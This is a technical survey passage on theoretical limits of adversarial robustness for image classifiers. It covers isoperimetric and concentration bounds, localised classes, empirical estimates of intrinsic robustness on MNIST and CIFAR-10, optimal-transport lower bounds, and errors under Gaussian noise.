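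Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can protect a practical task such as image classification. Photographs do not normally carry digital signatures, and a signature check would also reject harmless changes such as compression or cropping. Ordinary networks have no comparable computational barrier to attack.

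## What if the data occupy only a small part of the space?

The limits for random bit strings and for all digital images treat every possible input as equally likely. Shafahi and colleagues relaxed this assumption by allowing the inputs of a class to have any distribution with bounded density on the sphere or the solid cube. Let U be the highest density of the class divided by the density of the uniform distribution. A class spread evenly over the whole space has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a thousandth of it has U = 1,000.

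### The theorem on the sphere

Suppose that a classifier f gives the label c to at most half of the unit sphere in d dimensions. Consider the inputs of class c that f mislabels, together with those that lie within distance ε of a point with another label. They make up at least a share

1 − U · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

of the class. For the proof, let B be the set of points that f does not label c. B covers at least half of the sphere, so its ε-neighbourhood is at least as large as that of a hemisphere. By the bound for hemispheres, at most a share √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2) of the sphere lies outside B_ε. An input of class c is safe only if it lies there, and the class has at most U times as much probability there as the uniform distribution.

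The proof uses the corrupted-input definition and does not require f to make any errors, so the limit also applies to a perfect classifier. A moderately large U has little effect on the limit. In 1,000 dimensions, raising U from 1 to 1,000 increases the distance at which at most 1% of the class is safe from about 0.09 to 0.15 radians.

### The theorems on the solid cube

The same proof works on the solid cube [0,1]^d with its own isoperimetric inequality. If f gives the label c to at most half of the cube, the ε-neighbourhood of the other half has volume at least Φ(√(2π) ε). The safe points therefore have volume at most 1 − Φ(√(2π) ε). A standard estimate for the tail of a Gaussian is

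1 − Φ(t) ≤ exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)) for t > 0.

Setting t = √(2π) ε turns this into exp(−πε²)/(2πε). So at least a share

1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε)

of class c is mislabelled or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε.

The paper gives exp(−2πε²) instead, because its appendix omits the factor ½ in the exponent of the Gaussian tail. At ε = 1, the isoperimetric inequality allows at most 0.6% of the cube to be safe. The correct formula gives a limit of 0.7%, but the printed one gives only 0.03%. The printed formula is false for large d. For example, in thousands of dimensions, about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ of the cube is more than 1.5 away from the half where the average coordinate is at most 1/2, which exceeds the printed limit of 0.8 × 10⁻⁷. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the corrected exponent.

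For attacks that change at most k coordinates by any amount, the corresponding share is at least

1 − 2U · exp(−k²/d).

This follows from applying the product form of McDiarmid's inequality to a set of measure at least one half. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and U = 1, changing 893 of the 150,528 channel values is enough for 99% of the class.

### When the bound becomes empty

The ℓ2 bound gives no information until ε reaches about √(ln U/π). This threshold grows slowly with U, but U can grow exponentially with dimension. The table shows the effect for colour images of 32 by 32 pixels (d = 3,072) when each class is spread evenly over a smaller cube, which limits every channel value to part of its range.

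| Part of the range in use | U | ε at which the bound covers 99% of the class |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.93 |
| 99% | 3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 |
| 90% | 4 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 10.2 |
| 50% | about 10⁹²⁵ | 26.0 |
| 4.3% | about 10⁴¹⁹¹ | 55.4 |

The full cube has diameter 55.4, and two random points in it are typically 22.6 apart. So in the last two rows, the bound applies only to changes larger than the distance between unrelated images. If U grows like e^(ad) for some constant a, the required ε grows like √d, as the diameter does, so high dimension no longer gives the attacker an advantage.

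Such a class can be more robust. In the 50% case, a classifier can give the class's label to every point within ℓ2 distance 5.6 of the smaller cube. This region takes up only about a quarter of the full cube, but no change of ℓ2 size up to 5.6 can alter the label of any input in the class.

Shafahi and colleagues also show that at least one input of a class has an adversarial example if the label covers less than half of the cube and the class occupies a volume of at least ½ exp(−πε²). For ε = 10 this volume is about 2 × 10⁻¹³⁷. A class of 224 by 224 colour images falls below even that if every channel value is confined to 99.7% of its range.

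If the images of a class lie on a surface of lower dimension, they have no volume and U is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little uniform noise to every pixel and counting the noise as part of the attack. This makes U finite, but with noise of up to 0.05 in either direction, U can still be as high as 10^d, so the noise does not make the bound useful.

### Why the limit is weak for ℓ∞ attacks

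On the cube, the theorem gives the same bound for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, because the largest change to any coordinate never exceeds the ℓ2 size of the whole change. But an ℓ∞ attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 1 can replace any image with any other, so only much smaller limits are interesting. At a limit of ε = 0.05, the inequality guarantees only that a set filling half of the cube expands to fill at least 55% of it.

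If every value can change by up to 0.05, the half of the space where the first coordinate is at most 1/2 grows to exactly 55%, however many coordinates there are. A classifier based on average brightness is far less robust, because changing every value by 0.05 moves the average of a random 32 by 32 colour image by almost ten standard deviations. A limit on the robustness of all classifiers must also hold for the one that uses only the first coordinate.

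The bound is stronger for rare labels, because the region with other labels starts out larger. If f assigns label c to a thousandth of the cube and U = 1,000, at least 35% of the class is vulnerable at ε = 0.05.

### Enlarged digits and CIFAR-10

To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. This multiplies the dimension by b² and every ℓ2 distance between images by b. They prove that the limits on robustness also grow by a factor of b. If every classifier for the original digits has adversarial examples within ε for a share p of the images in a class, then every classifier for the enlarged digits has them within bε for at least the same share, and vice versa.

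The proof converts classifiers from one size to the other.

- A classifier for large images can label small ones after each pixel has been copied into a block. A change of size ε to the small image becomes a change of size bε.
- A classifier for small images can label large ones after averaging each block. A change of size bε to the large image becomes a change of size at most ε, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

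Enlarging the digits therefore does not change how hard they are to classify robustly, relative to the size of the image. Yet the networks that Shafahi and colleagues trained in the ordinary way became much easier to fool as the images grew from 28 by 28 to 112 by 112 pixels. With adversarial training, the networks withstood perturbations that roughly doubled in size each time the side length doubled, as the theorem allows. The ordinary networks were thus weak on large digits because of how they were trained, not because of a limit on robustness.

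Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits of 56 by 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both tasks have ten classes and almost the same dimension (3,136 and 3,072), but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute part of the difference to U. Neighbouring pixels are less strongly correlated in CIFAR-10, so its classes are more spread out and should have a smaller U. They call this greater image complexity.

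The comparison shows that dimension alone does not determine robustness. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they did not measure U and the two tasks also differ in how far apart their classes are. For the enlarged digits, U is infinite because the set of images made of identical blocks has zero volume, so the cube theorem cannot explain those results either.

### Robust classification requires a small safe set

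If spread-out classes cannot be robust, robust classes must be confined to small sets. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove a result of this kind in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* and call such classes "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prefer "localised", which avoids confusion with concentration of measure.

The inputs lie in the unit ball in d dimensions, at least ε away from its surface. Suppose the classifier f has an adversarial risk of at most δ at distance ε. Then for at least one class k, f correctly labels at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class under every change of size ε. Let A be the region that f labels k, and let S be the set of points in A that stay in A under every such change. Then S contains at least a fraction 1 − δ of class k.

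Adding a ball of radius ε to S gives a set that is still inside A. With ω for the volume of the unit ball, the Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives

V(A)^(1/d) ≥ V(S)^(1/d) + ω^(1/d) ε.

Since A lies in the unit ball, ω is at least V(A). Hence

V(S) ≤ (1 − ε)^d V(A) ≤ exp(−εd) V(A).

For ε = 0.1 and d = 3,072, S takes up less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of A.

Much of this smallness comes from using the unit ball, which has almost all its volume near the surface. Inputs at least 0.1 from the surface lie in a ball with 0.9^d of the volume, whatever the classifier does. The theorem therefore adds information only if A is much smaller than the whole ball.

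On the solid cube, the requirement depends on how ε compares with the size of the cube. If a label again covers at most half of the cube, its safe points can fill at most 40.1% of the cube at ε = 0.1. Two classes almost reach this limit when one contains the inputs with a first coordinate below 0.4 and the other contains those with a first coordinate above 0.6. A threshold at 0.5 classifies both robustly. At ε = 2.8, which is about a twentieth of the cube's diameter for d = 3,072, the label's safe points can fill only about 2 × 10⁻¹² of the cube.

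### Why small sets are not enough

A small volume alone does not make a class robust, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Suppose each class k has a set S_k containing at least a fraction 1 − δ of its inputs, and at most a fraction γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an adversarial risk of at most δ + γ at distance ε.

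This classifier gives the label k to every point that is within ε of S_k but not within ε of any other class's set. If x lies in S_k and is more than 2ε from the other sets, every point within ε of x meets both conditions and so gets the label k. The classifier is therefore robust because the sets are separated, regardless of the volume of S_k.

Pal and colleagues describe an example on the sphere where the bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information. The distance of class 1 points from a fixed point P is uniform between 0 and 0.1 radians, so the class's density is infinite at P. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Their classifier puts the boundary 0.1 radians from P, so half of class 1 is vulnerable to perturbations of size ε = 0.05.

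Moving the boundary out to 0.8 radians from P makes the classifier much more robust. This is possible because, in 1,000 dimensions, almost all of class 2 lies close to 1.57 radians from P. Every input in class 1 then keeps its label under any change of up to 0.6 radians, and so do all but about one in 30 million inputs in class 2. If each class were instead spread evenly over its own half of the sphere, almost every input would be within 0.15 radians of a different label.

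An example from Lange and colleagues shows that robust classes can also be arbitrarily intermingled. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings, called codewords, that all differ from each other in many places. For n = 10,000, there are codes with more than 2^5,300 codewords in which any two differ in at least 1,000 places. If the data are uniform on such a code, we can label the codewords in any way and give every other string the label of the nearest codeword. Every codeword then keeps its label under any 499 bit flips. But if the labels are random, a million labelled examples give no information about the remaining labels, so the existence of a robust classifier does not mean that anyone can learn it.

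### Certificates for data near subspaces

The theorem of Pal and colleagues does not give a practical way to find the sets S_k. They do construct a classifier with robustness certificates for the special case where each class lies close to its own low-dimensional linear subspace.

The classifier tries to represent an input x as a combination of a few training images. It selects these images by solving a related problem over the vectors v that satisfy |⟨s, v⟩| ≤ 1 for every training image s, where ⟨s, v⟩ is the inner product. These vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. The classifier scales x by a constant λ and finds the point of the polytope nearest to λx. This point usually lies on a face where |⟨s, v⟩| = 1 for some of the training images, and those images vote on the label.

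Every input whose scaled version has its nearest point on the same face gets the same votes and therefore the same label. The certified region is thus a polyhedron instead of a ball, and it can be unbounded in some directions and narrow in others.

Pal and colleagues tested this method on MNIST digits scaled to length 1, using 10,000 training images, and compared it with randomized smoothing, which returns the label most often given to noisy copies of the input. The certified accuracy of smoothing fell below 10%, the level of random guessing, for changes of ℓ2 size about 0.06. Under attacks confined to the polyhedra, the smoothed classifier's actual accuracy fell below 10% at about 0.4, while the new classifier stayed at around 97%. This comparison favours the new classifier, because its label cannot change inside its polyhedra. In other directions, smoothing certifies changes that the polyhedra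 do not cover. The method also assumes that the training images lie exactly on the subspaces, which real images may not.

Later work extended the approach to other attacks and data. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) uses localisation to characterise when a classifier can withstand changes to a few coordinates. Its classifier uses axis-aligned boxes, which proved hard to train on data more complicated than MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for robustness, but only for a given classifier on a finite set of examples.

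Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, make the sets explicit by assuming that each class is Gaussian. The sets are ellipsoids around the class centres, so the conditions depend only on centres, covariances and distances. In high dimensions, however, these ellipsoids can overlap almost completely even when a flat boundary separates the classes well. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions with centres six standard deviations apart, a ball that contains 99% of one class also contains about 97% of the other.

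Their classifier avoids this problem by choosing the class under which the input is most probable, taking class sizes into account. For images, they apply it to the output of a pretrained network and divide the certified radius by the network's local Lipschitz constant. They report certificates against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5 for 78.2% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 60.2% for the best earlier method in their table. On ImageNet at size 1, they report 45.7%, below the 67.0% of a slower method based on a diffusion model. These figures are not strict guarantees, because they only estimate the Lipschitz constant, and an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large.

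### How localised are image classes?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation in three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures from ten AI image generators. For each class, they computed the volume of a box that contains all the sample images and is aligned with the directions in which the images vary most. They write this volume as exp(−λd), so a larger λ means a more localised class.

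| Images | Average λ at 32 by 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 by 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 2.91 |
| Food | 0.82 | 2.27 |
| AI-generated pictures | 1.28 | 2.70 |

A class inside such a box has U of at least exp(λd). With λ = 0.8, the cube theorem gives no useful bound until the mean squared change per channel value reaches about λ/π, or 0.25, which is equivalent to changing every value by half its range. Attacks typically needed mean squared changes between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

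The estimates of λ are probably too high, because the true classes may extend well beyond the boxes. The seed classes, for example, had only 300 original images each, and the researchers produced the rest by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering them. However, λ would have to be thousands of times smaller for the theorem to apply to these attacks.

In separate experiments at higher resolutions, networks became easier to fool as the images grew. The mean squared change that fooled one adversarially trained network on 90% of the seed images fell from 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ at 64 by 64 pixels to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ at 400 by 400. The total ℓ2 size of the change rose only from 2.9 to 3.2, although the images had 39 times as many pixels.

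Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or network architecture causes this trend. The averaging argument for the enlarged digits suggests that the trend does not come from a limit that applies to all classifiers. A classifier for large images can shrink them and then apply the network trained on small ones. Apart from small effects of resizing, this classifier withstands the same mean squared change as the small-image network, which is about 30 times what the network trained on large images withstood.

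## How concentrated are real image datasets?

Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, but we can estimate its concentration from samples. In 2019, Mahloujifar and colleagues framed this as a search for the set E whose ε-neighbourhood holds the smallest share of the images, among all sets that hold at least a share α. One minus that smallest share is the intrinsic robustness for classifiers with an error rate of at least α.

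Suppose the search finds a set that holds 5% of the images and has a neighbourhood that holds 7%. A classifier that is wrong only on this set has an error rate of 5% and an adversarial risk of 7%, so concentration does not force classifiers with a 5% error rate to have a risk above 7%. A search that finds only sets with much larger neighbourhoods proves much less, because it may have missed a set with a smaller one. Such searches therefore give lower bounds on intrinsic robustness, while the theorems for Gaussian space and the cube give upper bounds.

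The classifier in this argument is purely theoretical. To build it, we would already need to know the correct label of every image outside E.

### Why the search needs simple sets

We can estimate the measure of a set by the fraction of sample images in it, but this estimate is unreliable if the search may choose any set. For example, let E consist of a tiny ball around each image in 5% of the sample. If no other sample image lies within ε of these balls, both E and its ε-neighbourhood contain exactly 5% of the sample, so E seems not to grow. But E contains almost no new images, so its true measure is close to zero.

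Mahloujifar and colleagues avoid this by searching only families of sets simple enough for the sample counts to be accurate for every set in the family at once. The neighbourhoods must be simple too, because the estimate depends on the measures of both the set and its neighbourhood, and a simple set can have a complicated neighbourhood. When the researchers tried sets defined by a neural network, the results were much worse on new images than on the images used for the search.

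For ℓ∞ distance, they search sets containing everything outside T boxes, and for ℓ2 distance, they search unions of T balls. Both families can approximate any set as T grows. The researchers prove that the smallest neighbourhood found converges to the true minimum if the sample contains at least T⁴ images and the search always finds the best set in the family. Neither condition held in practice. The search was a heuristic, and 40 boxes would require 2.56 million images, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000. The evidence therefore comes from measuring each set on separate test images.

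The heuristic for ℓ∞ is based on the assumption that images form dense clusters and that errors far from these clusters do the least harm. It selects the images with the closest neighbours, groups them into T clusters and draws a box around each cluster. Everything outside the boxes becomes the error region. A common test setting for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets every channel value change by up to about 3% of its range. In this setting, the error region contained 5.9% of the test images and its neighbourhood contained 18.1%. The neighbourhood contained only 13.7% of the images used for the search, so some overfitting remained.

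The researchers compared such sets with networks that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained in 2018.

| Images | ε (ℓ∞) | Network: error rate | Network: adversarial risk | Set found: measure | Set found: measure of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration could not explain the network's high risk. On MNIST, the two risks were close, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network was near the intrinsic limit. That inference was valid only if the search had found nearly the best set, and a later search showed that it had not.

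### Gaussian data with other shapes and distances

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces. Their starting point is a version of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality for Gaussians whose coordinates may be correlated and have different variances. Let ν be such a distribution and Σ its covariance matrix. If p is at least 2 and we measure neighbourhoods in ℓp distance, then

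ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p).

Here ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch an ℓp length.

The proof starts with the standard Gaussian, where the ordinary inequality is enough. When p ≥ 2, a vector's ℓp length is at most its ℓ2 length, so an ℓp neighbourhood contains the ℓ2 neighbourhood of the same width. For any other Gaussian ν, multiplying a standard Gaussian vector by Σ^(1/2) and adding the mean gives a vector with distribution ν. This map stretches ℓp distances by at most a factor of ‖Σ^(1/2)‖_p, so the inequality extends to ν by the same argument as for other images of a Gaussian.

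For ℓ∞ distance we can improve the result by measuring the standard Gaussian vector in ℓ2 and only its image in ℓ∞. Moving the standard vector by an ℓ2 distance t changes coordinate i of the image by at most σᵢt, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that coordinate. If σ is the largest of these standard deviations, the map has Lipschitz constant σ, and

ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/σ).

This bound is exact, because the half-space defined by a threshold on the most variable coordinate attains it. The factor in the published theorem is at least σ and can be as large as σ√d when the coordinates are strongly correlated, as neighbouring pixels are.

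The exact bound does not depend on the number of pixels. If the most variable channel value has a standard deviation of a quarter of the brightness range, then for ε = 8/255 the slowest-growing set of measure 5% grows only to 6.4%. This set consists of the images in which one particular channel value is unusually high (or low). An attacker can enter it only from images already close to the threshold, and changing the other values does not help.

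### The search over half-spaces

Real images are not Gaussian, but half-spaces are also easy to search over. Their neighbourhoods are again half-spaces, and the distance from a point to a half-space has a simple formula. If w is a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the ℓ∞ distance is the ordinary ℓ2 distance divided by the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. For a half-space to grow slowly, the images must therefore vary widely along w, and this sum must be small.

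Prescott and colleagues start with the principal components of the images, the perpendicular directions that successively capture the most variation. They raise the entries of each component to increasing powers, which shifts weight towards the largest entries and turns w towards a single coordinate. For each candidate, they set the threshold so that the half-space contains a share α of the images, and they keep the half-space with the smallest neighbourhood.

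The first test of the method used 30,000 standard Gaussian vectors with 784 coordinates, for which the exact answer is known. With α = 5% and ε = 1, the true minimum is 25.95%. The half-space search found 26.4%, and the box search found 89.8%. With α = 50%, the neighbourhood of every set the box search found contained all the points.

A single cube shows why boxes drawn around clusters do so badly here. The cube centred at the origin that holds half of this Gaussian distribution extends from -3.3 to 3.3 in every coordinate. An attacker who can change every coordinate by 1 can move a point out of the cube unless all 784 of its coordinates are within 2.3 of zero, which is true of about one point in eight million. A box can also have one face near the data and the rest extremely far away, so that its outside is almost a half-space. The family therefore contained good sets, but the clustering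 heuristic did not search for them.

The next table compares the two searches on images.

| Images | α | ε (ℓ∞) | Neighbourhood found with boxes | Neighbourhood found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
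| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the half-space contained 5.2% of the test images, so the attack added only about one percentage point. The intrinsic robustness for classifiers with a 5% error rate is therefore about 93.7% or higher, close to the 95% they can reach without an attack. On MNIST, the estimate fell from more than 7% to 1.8%, so the 2018 network was not near the limit after all.

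Results are similar for straight-line (ℓ2) distance. Using unions of balls, Mahloujifar and colleagues had already found a CIFAR-10 set whose measure grew only from 5.1% to 5.8% when the set was expanded by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49.

Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important reason why existing classifiers are weak on these images. The conclusion is sound for the image sets and attack sizes they tested, because one slow-growing set is enough to refute the claim that every error region must grow quickly. However, a learning algorithm may still be unable to find a classifier with such an error region.

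### Errors on ambiguous images

A classifier is unlikely to make all its mistakes in a half-space of unusually bright images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) illustrates the problem with two equally common Gaussian classes. For small α, the slowest-growing set lies on the far side of one class, away from the other, where the correct label is easiest to tell.

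For example, suppose the classes have standard deviation 1 and centres at −3 and 3, and the true label depends on the sign of the first coordinate. A classifier that errs only on the half-space below −5.05 errs on 1% of the inputs, and its adversarial risk at ε = 1 is 7.3%. A classifier that puts its threshold at 0.95 instead of 0 also errs on 1% of the inputs, but its adversarial risk is 8.4%. A misplaced threshold is a much more plausible error, and here it also reduces robustness slightly more.

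To exclude implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans use the labels that people gave to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They define the label uncertainty of an image as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. If 70% of people choose the official label "cat" and 30% choose "dog", it is 0.6. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7.

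The images that trained networks misclassify are also harder for people. The average label uncertainty is below 0.1 for the whole test set, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the images that the leading robust networks misclassified. As networks became more accurate, the average for the images they still misclassified rose. Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search, this time requiring the error region to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. They used unions of cubes for ℓ∞ and unions of balls for ℓ2.

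At 8/255 and an error rate of 8%, the condition lowered the estimated intrinsic robustness from about 90% to about 82%. The best network in the comparison had about the same error rate and classified 66% of the images correctly under attack.

Zhang and Evans's method does not establish their claim that 82% is the maximum robustness one can hope for. Their search is again a heuristic over a restricted family of sets, so a better search might find a set that meets the condition and grows more slowly. Switching from boxes to half-spaces had raised an estimate for the same images by 12 points. The threshold of 0.17 also comes from existing networks, so even if the 82% were exact, it would not limit a future classifier whose mistakes fall on less ambiguous images.

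Another of their experiments suggests that the most ambiguous images account for little of the problem. They let a robust network decline to answer on the 2% of test images with the highest label uncertainty. Its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%, close to the 60.7% it would have reached had it failed on all of those images. Most of its failures were on images whose labels people found clearer.

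### Pairing images from different classes

Optimal transport gives a limit that does not assume an error rate. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) considers two equally likely classes and uses the corrupted-input definition. Suppose an image of a cat and an image of a dog both lie within ε of some third image. An attacker can turn either one into the third image. Every classifier gives that image only one label, so it misclassifies at least one of the two under attack.

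The next step is to pair as much of one class with the other as possible, using each image only once. If a share m of each class can be paired this way, every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least m/2. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that some classifier attains this value. For finite sets of images, the result is essentially a classical theorem about matchings in graphs. For example, if at most ten pairs can be formed from 100 cats and 100 dogs, some classifier fails on only ten of the 200 images.

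This limit depends on the labels, unlike the concentration of the images as a whole. At ε = 0.5, an ℓ∞ attacker can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey image. If the ten digits are equally common, no classifier can then assign more than about a tenth of the images to their original digits. A transport bound for ten classes reflects this, but a half-space whose measure grows slowly when expanded does not, because the error-region definition counts a label as a mistake only if it differs from the true label of the perturbed image.

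On MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between their bound and the best robust networks widened as ε grew, most of all on CIFAR-10. For ℓ∞ attacks, the bound is close to zero according to Prescott and colleagues, so it places little limit on robustness. At ε = 8/255, two CIFAR-10 images can be perturbed into the same image only if they differ by at most 16/255 in each of their 3,072 channel values, and images of different classes are rarely that similar.

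A bound near zero for a sample does not show that robust classification is possible for the whole distribution. For example, suppose two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have standard deviation 1 and centres 2 apart. Every classifier errs on at least 16% of inputs without an attack and at least half under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. But two random inputs are about 78 apart, so in a sample of a few thousand, no pairs form until ε exceeds 35, and the sample's bound is zero for any smaller ε. In general, the lowest risk on a sample is on average no higher than the lowest risk on the distribution, because a classifier can fit chance patterns in the sample.

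*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives bounds for the distribution itself by combining optimal transport with the high-dimensional geometry of each class. Such bounds need assumptions about the classes that cannot be fully checked from a finite sample.

### More than two classes

With more than two classes, three or more images from different classes can lie near the same point. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) builds on earlier work that handles this by giving each image a weight. The weight is the probability that a possibly randomized classifier labels the image correctly under attack. If several images, each from a different class, all lie within ε of one point, their weights add up to at most 1. The largest possible average weight is the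 highest robust accuracy any classifier can reach.

For three images of different classes that share a point, the average weight is at most one third. If we impose the condition only on pairs, each image can have weight one half, so the limit on accuracy rises to 50%. Ignoring larger groups therefore gives a valid but weaker limit, with far fewer conditions to check.

García Trillos and García Trillos extend the method to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, which most networks are trained to minimise. The cross-entropy loss is −ln v when the classifier gives the correct label a probability of v. The conditions on the weights stay the same, but the calculation minimises the average of −ln(weight). For the three images, the lowest possible cross-entropy is ln 3, or 1.10. The older bound, based on the error rate, is also valid for cross-entropy but gives only 0.67.

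They tested the method on 50 images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. When ε was small, considering groups of three images instead of only pairs made little difference. Even this small sample contains 15,000 pairs and 500,000 triples of images from different classes. Their solver did not always converge for cross-entropy at large ℓ∞ sizes. The experiment shows how the bounds behave but provides no evidence about CIFAR-10.

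### What the gap on CIFAR-10 could mean

The table lists results on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 8/255. The first two rows are measurements of trained networks, and the others are estimates of what concentration allows.

| Source of the figure | Error rate without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained in 2018 | 12.7% | 47% |
| Best network in the comparison by Zhang and Evans (2021) | about 8% | 66% |
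| Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 14.2% | 71% |
| Boxes, Mahloujifar and colleagues | 5.9% | 82% |
| Half-spaces, Prescott and colleagues | 5.2% | 94% |
| No condition on labels, Zhang and Evans | 8% | 90% |
| Label uncertainty of at least 0.17, Zhang and Evans | 8% | 82% |

The 66% figure was the best result in a 2021 comparison, not a current record. Any later improvement at the same error rate narrows the gap to the estimates, but a network with a different error rate needs its own estimate.

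The network with 66% accuracy under attack failed on the other 34% of images. About 8 of those 34 percentage points were ordinary errors. If the estimates are accurate, concentration accounts for another 2 points and the label-uncertainty condition for another 8, which leaves 16 unexplained. If a better search raised the 82% estimate, the unexplained part would grow.

The Φ⁻¹ scale gives another way to compare the growth of the error regions, because on it a half-space in standard Gaussian space advances by exactly ε. The network's errors went from 8% to 34%, an advance of 0.99. The half-space found by Prescott and colleagues went from 5.2% to 6.3%, an advance of 0.09. The network's error region therefore grew far more than the distribution of images requires.

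One likely reason is that many successful attacks produce inputs that are not natural images, as experiments on generated images by Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggested. Mistakes on such inputs do not add to the ordinary error rate, so the concentration estimates do not cover them.

Learning may be another obstacle. The slow-growing sets show that a robust classifier with a given error rate is geometrically possible, but training must find one from a limited number of labelled images. More data or better training methods may therefore shrink the gap, but we cannot tell from the concentration estimates by how much.

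## What do errors under random noise reveal about adversarial robustness?

Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every channel value of an image x produces noisy copies that follow a Gaussian distribution exactly. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality therefore applies to them without any assumption about the distribution of photographs. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this to relate a network's error rate on noisy images to its vulnerability to adversarial perturbations.

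### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues assume that the noise does not change the correct label, so a copy is an error if the network gives it any label other than the correct label of x. Let μ be the share of copies that are errors, and suppose it is below one half. Measured in units of σ, the copies have the standard Gaussian distribution, so the neighbourhood of the error region fills at least half of the space once its width reaches −Φ⁻¹(μ). At least half of the copies therefore lie within

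−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. If a network errs on 1% of copies with σ = 0.1, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, this distance is 0.23. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the noise itself has a length of about 39, which is 167 times as long.

The bound applies to typical noisy copies of x, not x itself. Suppose the classifier errs at exactly the points more than 38.96 from x. Then 1% of the noisy copies are errors and half of the copies lie within 0.16 of an error, but x is 38.96 from the nearest one. Conversely, a tiny ball of errors right beside x would hardly affect the error rate under noise.

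If the decision boundary is flat, the error region is a half-space and the formula gives the exact distance from x to the nearest error. If the boundary curves so that the error region is convex, that region lies entirely behind the hyperplane that touches it at the point nearest to x, so the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ) away. If the boundary curves the other way, so that the region of correct answers is convex, as in the example with the distant errors, the nearest error is at least that far away.

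### Measurements on trained networks

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the error nearest to the original image with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's loss. If the boundary between correctly and incorrectly classified images were flat, the nearest error would be 2.33σ away. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the distance they found was close to this prediction, both for ordinary networks and for networks trained on noisy images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated the most, with errors farther away than predicted.

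Individual images can deviate much more. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of about 0.25, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.19. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the network labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary that close would cause errors on 38% of the noisy copies.

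To test the isoperimetric bound, the researchers attacked 1,000 noisy copies of each image and recorded the median distance to an error. For all five networks, this distance was close to the maximum the bound allows. The attack may have missed closer errors, so the true distances may be somewhat shorter. Adversarial training increased the distances mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

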